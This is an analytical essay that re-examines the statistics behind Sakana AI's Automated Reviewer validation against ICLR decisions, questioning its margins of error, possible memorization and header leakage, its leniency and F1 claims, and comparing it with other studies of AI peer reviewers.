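On recent papers, the Automated Reviewer matches ICLR's decisions about as well as one NeurIPS committee matches another. Lu and colleagues ran it on 1,000 papers from ICLR 2017 to 2024 and on others from ICLR 2025, then compared its verdicts with the conference's decisions. Its balanced accuracy was 0.69 on the older papers and 0.66 on the 2025 papers, compared with 0.66 for the NeurIPS committees. The 2025 papers postdate o4-mini's knowledge cutoff, so the model should not have learned their outcomes in training.

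### The full results

| Measure | Human committee (NeurIPS 2021) | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | Random decision, 2017–2024 | Random decision, 2025 | Always reject, 2017–2024 | Always reject, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 ± 0.04 | 0.66 ± 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 0.73 | 0.65 ± 0.10 | 0.63 ± 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
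| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.62 ± 0.09 | 0.67 ± 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.69 ± 0.09 | 0.65 ± 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| False positive rate | 0.17 | 0.45 ± 0.10 | 0.52 ± 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| False negative rate | 0.52 | 0.17 ± 0.08 | 0.17 ± 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 2025 set must also have contained about 1,000 papers, judging from other figures. For one test, the group cut each set down to equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, which left 698 older papers and 876 from 2025. The older set therefore had 349 accepted papers and the 2025 set had 438. Rejecting every paper would have been right for 56% of the 2025 set, so the 438 accepted papers made up the other 44%. Sakana AI writes that it tested the reviewer against "thousands of actual human decisions", which means about 2,000 across the two sets.

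The Automated Reviewer's balanced accuracy is clearly better than chance. Its plain accuracy is lower than the human committee's, and on the older papers it only matches the accuracy of rejecting every paper. Lu and colleagues describe its accuracy and false positive rate as comparable to the human figures, but the table doesn't support this. The Automated Reviewer would accept about half of the papers that ICLR rejected, while the second NeurIPS committee accepted 17% of the papers the first had rejected.

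Most of the margins in the table look too wide. With 1,000 papers, an accuracy of 0.65 should have a 95% margin of about ±0.03, but the published margin is ±0.10, which is what about 100 papers would give. The margins on F1, AUC and the two error rates also look too wide, and only those on balanced accuracy fit the stated sample. The random baseline for the older papers is identical on all six measures to the one in the design tests, and the margins there also suggest about 100 papers. The group may have calculated the wide margins on a smaller sample, in which case the main test was more precise than the table implies.

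### What the significance tests show

Lu and colleagues write that their results "are statistically significant" and cite two tests. Only one of the two found a significant difference.

The first was a two-sample z-test, which divides the gap between two proportions by the gap that chance alone would typically produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of papers, and p is the accuracy across both sets of papers combined. By convention, a z above about 2 or below about −2 counts as statistically significant. The researchers applied the test to the balanced samples, where accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal. The last column below is not in the paper but is calculated from the accuracies and sample sizes.

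| Papers | Automated Reviewer | Human committee | z | p-value | Reviewer's lead over humans, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2017–2024 | 0.691 (698 papers) | 0.660 (412 papers) | −1.00 | 0.319 | −3 to +9 points |
| ICLR 2025 | 0.660 (876 papers) | 0.663 (412 papers) | 0.10 | 0.921 | −6 to +5 points |

The p-value of 0.319 means that if the true accuracies were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. This does not show that the accuracies are equal, because a test can miss a real difference when the samples are too small. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about MLR-Bench, a benchmark whose developers found no significant difference between a language-model judge and human experts.

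For the older papers, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.691 × 0.309/698 + 0.660 × 0.340/412) ≈ 0.029

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or 0.057. The reviewer's measured lead is 0.031, so its true lead could plausibly be from −0.026 to 0.088. For 2025, the same calculation gives a range of −0.058 to 0.052. These differences are large because a committee is only 16 points above guessing. A reviewer 6 points worse would have less than two-thirds of that advantage.

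Discarding rejected papers to balance the samples also wasted data. Calculating balanced accuracy from the error rates on all the papers narrows the intervals to about −1 to +8 points for the older set and −5 to +5 for the 2025 set.

To show that two reviewers perform equally well, a researcher has to choose the largest difference that would still count as equal, then show that the data rule out anything larger. The usual test is whether a 90% interval for the difference lies within that limit in both directions. On all the 2025 papers, the interval runs from about −4 to +4 points, so the result would pass with a limit of five points and fail with a limit of three. On the older papers, the Automated Reviewer could be several points better than the committee but is unlikely to be noticeably worse. This is reasonable evidence for "roughly human level", although anyone choosing a limit now has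 already seen the results.

Testing the Automated Reviewer on more ICLR papers would barely make its comparison with human reviewers more precise. The human figure comes from only 764 NeurIPS papers and has a margin of error of about ±4 points, which would remain even if the Automated Reviewer's score were measured perfectly. A more precise comparison would require another two-committee experiment.

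The second test was a bootstrap on F1, which estimates uncertainty by drawing papers at random from the original sample, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the result each time. The group did this 5,000 times to see how much the difference between the program's F1 and the human F1 varied. The program's F1 was higher by 0.128 on the older papers (95% interval 0.060 to 0.200) and by 0.172 on the 2025 papers (0.105 to 0.241), with p below 0.001 in both cases.

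Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the program's lead on F1. But the test doesn't show whether the lead comes from better judgement, from accepting more papers or from differences between the samples. The test does confirm that the margins of error for F1 in the main table are too wide. The difference between the program's and the committee's F1 scores has a margin of about ±0.07, which would be impossible if the program's score were uncertain by ±0.09.

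### Could the model have remembered the decisions?

o4-mini's training data may have included the decisions on the older papers, for example from their OpenReview pages. It may also have included later work that built on those papers. If hundreds of later papers used a method introduced in a 2017 paper, a model trained on those later papers could predict that the 2017 paper was accepted, even without having seen the decision.

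Neither kind of knowledge exists for a paper that The AI Scientist has just written. Using the older results to support the reviewer's judgement of new papers therefore requires the separate assumption that memory contributed little to those results.

The group first tested for memorization in 2024. It gave language models the beginnings of old ICLR reviews, and they came nowhere near reproducing the rest exactly. This is only weak evidence that the models hadn't memorized the decisions, because a decision is a single yes or no, and a model could remember that a paper was accepted without remembering a sentence of its reviews.

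The 2026 comparison between older and newer papers is a better test. Lu and colleagues take the fall from 69% to 66% as a sign that contamination may exist, but conclude that it had "at most, a minimal effect" because the 2025 score still matches the human one. That conclusion doesn't follow, because how much memory contributed to the older score depends on the size of the fall, not on the human score. The 2025 score shows only how well the reviewer does without remembered decisions.

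The size of the fall is uncertain too. In the evened-out samples it is 3.1 points with a margin of about 4.6, so the true change could range from a rise of about 1.5 points to a fall of nearly 8. The data are compatible with no memorisation, or with enough to explain a substantial part of the older result.

Even a precisely measured fall could have other causes, because the two sets differ in more than whether the model could have seen them. ICLR accepted 35% of the papers in the older set and 44% of those in the 2025 set. The topics and human reviewers also changed. The fall would understate the effect of memory if the 2025 decisions were easier to predict for some unrelated reason, and overstate it if they were harder.

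The false negative rate was 0.17 in both periods, while the false positive rate rose from 0.45 to 0.52, so the whole fall in agreement comes from rejected papers. If the model had mainly been recognising famous accepted papers, its false negative rate should have risen in the later period. The rise in false positives could come from a change in the rejected papers, such as better writing, or from the model having memorised earlier rejections, and the error rates can't separate these two explanations.

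Running both sets through a newer model whose training data extend past the 2025 decisions could help explain the three-point drop in the score. If the drop remained, the likely cause would be the papers. If it disappeared, memorization would seem more important, although a newer model might also be better at judging recent work.

None of this uncertainty affects the 2025 score of 0.66 as an estimate of how the reviewer does on papers whose outcomes it can't know, so that is the figure to use for new papers. Sakana AI gives 69% in its announcement and says separately that the reviewer also matches human judgements on papers from after the cutoff.

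### Comparing ICLR papers with NeurIPS papers

The Automated Reviewer and the human committee judged papers from different conferences and mostly different years. Each score depends partly on how hard the papers were to judge and how consistent the original decisions were.

The share of accepted papers also differs, at 27% in the NeurIPS data and 35% and 44% in the two ICLR sets. Balanced accuracy corrects for this, but F1 doesn't. A human committee with the NeurIPS error rates would have an F1 score of about 0.57, rather than the reported 0.49, if the sample had the same share of accepted papers as the 2025 set. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the samples could explain why their program scores higher than people on F1.

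Withdrawn papers may bias the comparison in the other direction, against the program. The acceptance rate in the 2025 set is 44%, well above ICLR's official 32%, probably because the set leaves out withdrawn papers. The human figure leaves them out too, but they made up only 13% of the papers in the NeurIPS experiment, compared with about a quarter of valid submissions at ICLR 2026. Authors are more likely to withdraw after bad reviews, so the ICLR sets have probably lost more of the easy rejections, which would make the remaining papers harder to classify.

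Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison "is not exact". They defend it as "the only possible comparison" because only ICLR has the public decisions and only NeurIPS 2021 has a modern two-committee experiment.

That is fair if the human standard has to be a second committee's decision and the researchers have only public data. But the NeurIPS organisers know which papers went to two committees, and could run the Automated Reviewer on those papers. ICLR also publishes individual reviewers' scores, so researchers could hold out one human reviewer per paper and compare how well that person and the program predict the average score of the remaining reviewers. This would compare the program with one reviewer rather than a whole committee, but on the same papers.

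*Nature*'s referees had a chance to raise such questions, and the journal has made their reports available. The referees were Lu Chen, Julian Togelius, Kai Yu and at least one other, who is anonymous.

### Final versions and original submissions

The PDFs may also have given the program an advantage. In the group's 2024 test on 500 papers from ICLR 2022, the rejected papers were the original submissions, but the accepted ones were final versions, because the group found only those on OpenReview. The group listed this as a limitation of the test.

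A paper's final version has usually improved since the original decision, because its authors have seen the reviews and may have added experiments, fixed errors and rewritten unclear passages. A program that rates the final versions higher could be responding to changes that the review process produced. The human committees at NeurIPS did not have this advantage, since both reviewed the same submission.

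The final version of a paper can also reveal the decision directly. ICLR's standard template prints a line at the top of each page saying whether the paper is under review or has been published at the conference, and only final versions show the authors' names. PyMuPDF normally extracts this text with the rest of the paper, so without a cleaning step the decision could appear in the first line of the prompt.

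Lu and colleagues don't specify which version of each paper they used in the 2026 validation, or mention removing headers or author names. It is therefore unclear whether the problem from 2024 carried over.

The Automated Reviewer can't be consistently using the header, because a program that did would get nearly every paper right, and the reviewer gets about a third wrong on the balanced samples. A smaller leak could still matter. If the header or the names led the reviewer to the correct verdict on one paper in ten, and it judged the rest on their content, the leak would account for 0.10 of its 0.66 balanced accuracy. The remaining 0.56 would come from the other nine-tenths of the papers, so its true score on those would be 0.62, which is below the human committee's. No one has shown that such a leak exists, but repeating the test on original submissions, with headers and names removed,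 would show whether it does.

### Do the scores agree as well as the verdicts?

The main test covers accept-or-reject verdicts. The available comparison of overall scores is from 2024, when the Automated Reviewer ran on GPT-4o. On the 500 papers from ICLR 2022, its scores had a correlation of 0.18 with the average human score, compared with 0.14 between two randomly chosen human reviewers of the same paper. The researchers concluded that the Automated Reviewer agreed with the average human reviewer more closely than individual human reviewers agreed with each other.

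These two correlations aren't comparable, because an average of several reviews is easier to predict than a single one. If r is the correlation between any two human reviewers, the expected correlation between one reviewer and the average of k others is

r / √[(1 + (k − 1)r)/k]

With r = 0.14, this gives a correlation of 0.21 for three other reviewers and 0.23 for four. We would therefore expect a human reviewer, measured the same way as the program, to score slightly higher than the program's 0.18. But with only 500 papers, each correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.09, which is too wide to tell which does better.

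The human correlation of 0.14 is also surprisingly low. González-Márquez and Kobak found 0.40 across ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2024. The gap is too large to be due to chance, and the reason for it is unclear. If 0.40 is closer to the true correlation for these papers, one reviewer's scores should correlate at about 0.5 with the average of three others, far above the 2024 program's correlation.

The AUC values in the 2026 test probably aren't evidence about the reviewer's 1 to 10 scores, because Lu and colleagues seem to have calculated them from its accept and reject verdicts alone. They describe AUC as measuring how well the reviewer ranks papers across all possible cutoffs, but the published values match what the verdicts would produce without the scores. For the older papers, the verdicts' error rates of 0.45 and 0.17 give an AUC of 0.69, and the table lists 0.69. For 2025, the error rates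 give 0.655, and the table lists 0.65. The same holds for nearly every configuration in the design tests.

Zhang and colleagues argue that checking an automatic evaluator against people validates it only for the property checked. Here that property is the decision to accept or reject. A reviewer with these error rates could rank papers within the accepted and rejected groups well or almost at random, and the results in the table would be the same.

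## Where the reviewer draws the line between accept and reject

The Automated Reviewer has a balanced accuracy of 0.66 on the 2025 papers, the same as the second human committee at NeurIPS, but it is more lenient. It accepts 52% of the papers that ICLR rejected and rejects 17% of those that ICLR accepted, while the NeurIPS committee accepts 17% of rejected papers and rejects 52% of accepted ones. Their scores match because balanced accuracy weights the two error rates equally.

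Lu and colleagues call the program's false positive rate comparable to the human one, but it is at least twice as high even at the lower ends of the published ranges, which are 0.35 for the older papers and 0.42 for those from 2025. They were more direct in 2024, when they wrote that the GPT-4o version's rate of 0.31 was higher than the human rate and left room for improvement. The o4-mini version accepts an even larger share of rejected papers.

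### How many papers it would accept

The published error rates are enough to work out what share of all papers the Automated Reviewer accepts. If the conference accepted a share p of the papers, the reviewer's share is

p × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − p) × false positive rate

For the older set this is 0.35 × 0.83 + 0.65 × 0.45, or 58%. For 2025 it is 0.44 × 0.83 + 0.56 × 0.52, or 66%. Someone who doesn't know the conference's decision can use the same figures to work out how informative a verdict is.

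| | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | Second committee, NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of papers the conference accepted | 35% | 44% | 27% |
| Share the reviewer accepts | 58% | 66% | 26% |
| Conference acceptances among papers the reviewer accepts | 50% | 56% | 51% |
| Conference acceptances among papers the reviewer rejects | 14% | 22% | 19% |

An "accept" from the Automated Reviewer is weak evidence. It raises the chance that ICLR accepted a 2025 paper from 44% to 56%. By comparison, an "accept" from the second NeurIPS committee nearly doubled the chance, from 27% to 51%. The Automated Reviewer's rejections are more informative, since they halve the chance of acceptance for the 2025 papers and more than halve it for the older ones.

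An "accept" from the program isn't equivalent to one from ICLR, but there are reasons to be lenient about its high false positive rate. Conference decisions depend partly on luck, so even a perfect reviewer would "wrongly" accept some rejected papers. The printed prompts also don't specify what share of papers a conference accepts, so o4-mini may be judging whether a paper is good enough to publish, while the conference is choosing the best of its submissions.

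### Separating judgement from leniency

We can use a simple model to tell whether the program and the committee differ in how well they judge papers or only in how strict they are. Suppose a reviewer forms an overall impression of each paper's quality, which we treat as a number. These numbers follow a bell curve for papers the conference accepted, and another bell curve of the same width, centred lower, for papers it rejected. The reviewer accepts every paper whose number is above some cutoff.

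The distance d between the two centres measures judgement, since a reviewer with a large d rarely confuses the groups. The cutoff measures leniency. If z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the area below it, the two error rates give

d = z(1 − false negative rate) − z(false positive rate)

The distance between the curves is z(0.48) − z(0.17) = −0.05 + 0.95 = 0.90 standard deviations for the human committee and z(0.83) − z(0.52) = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 for the Automated Reviewer on the 2025 papers. On this model, the two are equally good at telling accepted papers from rejected ones. The committee's cutoff is half a standard deviation above the midpoint between the curves and the Automated Reviewer's is half a standard deviation below it, so each one's false acceptance rate equals the other's false rejection rate.

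Each value of d has a margin of error of about ±0.2, so the data can't establish a match this close. On the older papers, the Automated Reviewer's d is 1.08, which is somewhat better than the committee's, though some of that advantage could come from memorized decisions.

### Why F1 rewards leniency

The Automated Reviewer beats human reviewers most clearly on F1, but most of that lead comes from the mix of papers and from where the program sets its cutoff between accept and reject.

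F1 is twice the number of papers that both the reviewer and the conference accept, divided by the number the reviewer accepts plus the number the conference accepts. Suppose the score is F and the reviewer accepts one more paper, which the conference accepted with probability q. On average, the numerator grows by 2q and the denominator by 1, so the score tends to rise when q is greater than F/2. At an F1 of 0.67, this means accepting any paper with more than about a one-in-three chance of having been accepted by the conference. To maximise F1, the reviewer should therefore accept some papers that the conference probably rejected.

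*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves what happens in the extreme case. A classifier that can't distinguish the items at all gets its highest expected F1 by labelling every one of them positive. For a reviewer that accepts every paper, precision equals the base rate p and recall is 1, so

F1 = 2p/(1 + p)

This gives 0.52 on the older ICLR papers and 0.61 on the 2025 papers, both higher than the human committee's 0.49. The comparison is unfair to the committee because only 27% of the papers in its set were accepted, and accepting everything in that set would score just 0.42. The table below estimates the committee's score on the ICLR sets, first with its own error rates and then, using the bell-curve model, with it accepting as many papers as the Automated Reviewer does. All rows except the first and last are calculated from the published figures.

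| F1 score | ICLR 2017–2024 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human committee, as reported for NeurIPS 2021 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Accepting every paper | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Committee's error rates at ICLR's base rate | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Committee made as lenient as the Automated Reviewer | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Automated Reviewer, as reported | 0.62 | 0.67 |

On the older papers, the Automated Reviewer's reported F1 lead over human reviewers is 0.13. The base rate accounts for about 0.04 of that and leniency for about 0.06, which leaves 0.02 or 0.03 that could reflect better judgement. On the 2025 papers, the base rate and leniency account for the whole lead. A committee with the human error rates could raise its F1 on those papers from 0.57 to 0.61 by accepting every paper.

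In their caveat about F1, Lu and colleagues mention the difference between the sets of papers but not the cutoff, which by these estimates matters at least as much.

The group's own tables show that a reviewer can get a high F1 with almost no ability to tell accepted papers from rejected ones. In the 2024 test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted every paper that ICLR had accepted and 95% of those ICLR had rejected. Its balanced accuracy was 0.52, barely better than guessing, but its F1 was 0.55. The final GPT-4o reviewer had an F1 of 0.57 in the same test, which Lu and colleagues described as "superhuman".

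### Moving the line with one instruction

In the design tests, the group tested a prompt instruction that told o4-mini what to do when it was unsure about a paper. The table below shows the results for single reviews, with the committee's results for comparison. The last column is calculated from the error rates.

| Instruction when unsure | False positive rate | False negative rate | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | F1 | Share of papers accepted |
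|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 92% |
| None (base prompt) | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 59% |
| Reject | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 32% |
| Human committee | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 26% |

The instruction changed the share of accepted papers from 32% to 92%. The model was the same and so was the review form.

The bell-curve model predicts the effect of the stricter prompt quite well. If we start from the base prompt's error rates and move only the cutoff until the false positive rate is 0.18, the model predicts a false negative rate of 0.40. The test found 0.41. So the instruction seems to have made o4-mini stricter without making it better or worse at judging papers.

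Lu and colleagues write that neither instruction meaningfully improved on the base prompt, which is true for balanced accuracy and F1. But telling the model to reject when unsure raised accuracy by nine points, cut the false positive rate by more than half, and brought the share of accepted papers close to the conference's 35%.

The stricter version can be compared most directly with the human committee because their false positive rates are almost the same. It misses 41% of accepted papers, while the committee misses 52%. The program looks slightly better, but the evidence is weak. If the design tests used about 100 papers, as their margins of error suggest, only about 35 were accepted papers, and the 41% is uncertain by about 16 points either way. The test papers also seem to come from the years before o4-mini's knowledge cutoff.

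The choice of prompt depends on how bad it is to reject a good paper compared with accepting a weak one. Out of 1,000 papers with ICLR's older acceptance rate, the base prompt would wrongly accept about 293 and wrongly reject about 53. The stricter prompt would wrongly accept 117 and wrongly reject 144. Switching to the stricter prompt avoids 176 wrong acceptances but adds 91 wrong rejections, so the base prompt is better only if rejecting a good paper is at least about twice as bad as accepting a weak one. That threshold is higher when good papers are rarer, as they may be among drafts by The AI Scientist.

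The area-chair prompt's instruction to be "critical and cautious" doesn't seem to have made the final design stricter. In the design tests, the five-review version accepted 59% of papers, the same share as the single-review version.

### Setting the cutoff by score

In 2024, the group set strictness differently, ignoring the model's accept or reject field and accepting every paper whose overall score reached a chosen threshold. They set the threshold at 6 for GPT-4o, roughly the average score of accepted papers, and at 8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave higher scores.

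| 2024 reviewer | False positive rate | False negative rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, its own verdict | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, score of 6 or more | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its own verdict | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score of 8 or more | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Without the adjustment, the two models were at opposite extremes. GPT-4o accepted about 11% of the papers and Claude about 97%. With the score cutoffs, the shares were about 42% and 27%. (These figures assume that ICLR had accepted about 37% of the test papers, which is what most of the published accuracies imply.)

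GPT-4o's scores also often conflicted with its verdicts. It gave about 42% of papers a score of at least 6, which means "accept", but accepted only 11%, so it rejected at least three in ten papers despite giving them an "accept" score. The published review of "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", which gave the paper a 5 and rejected it, is a milder example of this conflict.

Lu and colleagues describe no score cutoff for the 2026 version and appear to use the model's accept or reject verdict unchanged, though they had to recalibrate the prompt before using the program on workshop papers. Relying on verdicts also affects the model comparison that led them to choose o4-mini. GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 0.54 in that comparison because it rejected 88% of accepted papers. The group had shown two years earlier that a score cutoff could partly correct this excessive rejection.

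The bell-curve model gives a rough comparison of the models with their strictness set aside. In the 2026 design tests, o4-mini's d is 1.16, GPT-4o's is 0.71 and GPT-4.1's is 0.65, so o4-mini still ranks above both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's is 1.24, slightly higher than o4-mini's, even though its reported balanced accuracy was nine points lower. But Claude missed only about one of 35 accepted papers, and two more misses would have cut its d to about 0.7. The tests therefore can't show whether Claude was as good as o4-mini or worse.

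Other researchers have found that language models give high scores to papers that conferences rejected. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), a cutoff score of 5 would have let through 479 of 500 rejected papers. It would also have let through most accepted papers, including 294 of 300 accepted as posters, as any cutoff that passes nearly everything would.

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) shows that a badly placed cutoff can hide useful judgement. It compared ways of using a language model to assess ICLR papers, including direct rating, in which the model scores each paper, and Elo, a system from chess that ranks entries by the results of head-to-head comparisons. With a fixed cutoff of 6, direct rating caught only 0.5% of the rejected papers, so it was useless as a filter.

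The study then set each method's cutoff so that it accepted the same share of papers as the conference. Direct rating now had the highest kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, and needed about a quarter as many model calls as Elo. But neither method was as accurate as rejecting every paper.

Matching the acceptance rate in this way would be a natural next test for the Automated Reviewer. The group could rank the ICLR papers by their average score over the five reviews, accept the top 35% or 44%, and compare the result with the conference's decisions. The Automated Reviewer's leniency would then no longer affect the comparison with people. The test would also check the scores themselves, which the published validation doesn't do. But it only works where the right acceptance rate is known, and a collection of AI-written papers has no such rate.

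### An outside test of the 2024 version

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested the earlier reviewer, running on GPT-4o, on ten human-written papers from OpenReview, five accepted and five rejected. It rejected nine of the ten. They concluded that it had a "strong conservative bias" and did not match human judgement.

Their more detailed counts contradict each other. They write that the nine rejections included four of the five papers humans had accepted, and that the only paper the reviewer accepted had been rejected on OpenReview. If the first statement is true, the reviewer accepted the fifth of those papers and agreed with the human decision on six papers in total. If the second is true, it rejected all five and agreed on only four. The contradiction appears in both the first version of the preprint and a later revision.

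The group's published error rates for GPT-4o's own verdicts make six more likely. With a false negative rate of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.04, the reviewer should accept, on average, 1.2 of five papers the conference accepted and 0.2 of five it rejected. If the reviewer accepts exactly one of the ten, the odds are between seven and eight to one that the conference accepted that paper. This doesn't settle what happened, but the group could check its records to find out.

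Either way, the nine rejections are close to the 8.6 expected from the 2024 figures, which give about a 58% chance of nine or more. With the score cutoff of 6, the expected number would be 5.4 and the chance of nine or more about 2%. Beel and colleagues say the reviewer's output includes an accept or reject recommendation, and they seem to have used that instead of the score.

The test is therefore good independent evidence that GPT-4o's own verdicts were very strict. It is much weaker evidence about whether the reviewer could tell good papers from bad ones, because ten papers are too few and good judgement is hard to detect when almost everything is rejected. The result also doesn't apply to the 2026 version, which uses o4-mini and is too lenient. The GPT-4o version rejected about three-quarters of the papers that ICLR had accepted, while the o4-mini version accepts about half of the papers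 that ICLR rejected.

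## Judging a review by what it says

One way to test an automatic reviewer is to compare its verdicts with those of people who judged the same papers. Another is to check whether each of its criticisms is correct, important, and backed by evidence in the review. Sakana AI's validation in *Nature* uses only the first test.

A reviewer can make the right decision about a paper without finding its most serious problems. Beel and colleagues ran the GPT-4o version on seven papers that The AI Scientist had written for them. It rejected all seven, and the researchers agreed that reputable venues would probably do the same. One of the papers was about choosing how many times to split a dataset when testing a model. The experiment was supposed to compare two, three, four and five splits, but the code used two every time and never reran the standard method that the paper claimed to beat. The reviews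 commonly complained that the research used only one small dataset. That was true, but it was the only dataset the researchers had supplied, and adding another would not have fixed the experiment on splits. The reviews made other valid points, but according to Beel and colleagues they missed all of the truly serious problems.

Conversely, two reviewers may find the same faults in a borderline paper and reach different verdicts because one of them thinks the faults are forgivable.

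### The 45-scientist study

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, list the *Nature* paper among the evaluations that cover only a review's verdict. For their own study, they recruited 45 scientists to rate 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers in the physical, biological and health sciences from *Nature* and its sister journals. For each paper, the journal had published the human reviews and the authors had posted the pre-review manuscript, so the AI and human reviewers judged the same version.

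The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each wrote up to five criticisms per paper and could open the supplementary files, read any submitted code and search the web. The scientists, who worked in each paper's subfield, first decided whether a criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2. If it was at least marginally significant, they decided whether the evidence was sufficient. A criticism is "fully positive" if it is correct, has the top significance rating and has sufficient evidence.

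| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct ones tended to be more important. For GPT-5.2, this greater importance outweighed the extra errors, and its lead over the best human on fully positive criticisms is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.009). The other two models did not differ significantly from the best human.

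The five-point limit makes this comparison harder to interpret. Human reviews averaged 8.8 criticisms and AI reviews 4.2. Kim and colleagues consider the limit a stricter test for the AI, but it may also have helped, because a reviewer limited to five points will leave out typos, which can't count as fully positive. The scientists could also probably tell which criticisms came from AI, since those had a distinctive layout, with a claim followed by quotations. Two scientists rating the same criticism agreed on its significance only 60% of the time.

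The scientists' most common complaint about the models, made in 54 of 260 comments about weaknesses, was that they didn't know what was normal in the field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail to reproduce the analysis. The expert replied that CERN keeps this material internally and doesn't expect authors to release it. In another 37 comments, the scientists pointed out that a model had criticised a paper for omitting something it contained. Claude Opus 4.5 faulted an air-quality paper for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper had an equation and several lines of text doing that.

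Kim and colleagues also paired criticisms of the same paper from different reviewers. About 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with about 3% of the pairs from two human reviewers. Those AI reviewers were models from three companies, whereas the Automated Reviewer's five reviews all come from o4-mini, so its reviews probably overlap even more.

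Kim and colleagues turned the study into a benchmark, PeerReview Bench, in which AI judges replace the scientists. Precision is the share of a reviewer's criticisms that are fully positive, and recall is the share of the best human criticisms that the reviewer also makes. Of the twelve models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, at 51%. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 94% but a recall of only 27%.

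The benchmark doesn't include o4-mini or Sakana's reviewer, but its results show that a model's age is a poor guide to the quality of its reviews. GPT-5.4 had a lower F1 than GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 23%, compared with 44% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. So although all the models in the 45-scientist study are newer than o4-mini, we can't estimate o4-mini's performance by assuming that older models are steadily worse.

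### AI reviews at AAAI-26

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-5 reviewed all 22,977 papers that entered full review for the 2026 AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. The reviews were labelled as AI-written and supplemented the human reviews without replacing any. They included no scores or recommendation, so this deployment tested only the content of the reviews.

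GPT-5 examined each paper in five stages: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could search for related work and run code to check the mathematics. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. In early tests, GPT-5 misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF, so the organisers also gave it a text version that preserved their structure. The Automated Reviewer works from raw extracted text, so it is likely to make similar mistakes.

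Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, each rating one review on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored higher on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead (0.67 points) for identifying technical errors. They scored worse for overemphasising minor issues, making technical errors of their own and giving unhelpful suggestions. About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Among committee members, 49% agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

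Respondents knew which reviews were AI-written and chose whether to answer. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews, while committee members supplied 71% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors are harsher about reviews of their own work, this difference in who responded would make the AI reviews look better in the overall averages. Biswas and colleagues analysed the two groups separately and found that authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

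For a second test that did not depend on opinions, they had a language model plant 783 errors in copies of 120 published papers, then checked whether the reviews found them. A review from a single prompt caught 43% of the errors, and the full system caught 64%. For errors about a paper's significance, such as how it compares with earlier work, the figures were 26% and 45%. The Automated Reviewer is closer to the single-prompt version.

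### AI reviews against paid experts

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with unusually good human reviews. The 134 human reviews, covering 124 manuscripts, came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to give academics detailed feedback on a manuscript before it is submitted to a journal. In a survey, 88% of authors rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

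Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, once with the same instructions as the human reviewers and no outside tools, and once with a custom prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then judged the AI and human reviews against each other. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) explains that GPT-5.5 saw every pair in both orders, and that a review won only if it came out ahead both times. This guards against bias toward whichever review comes first.

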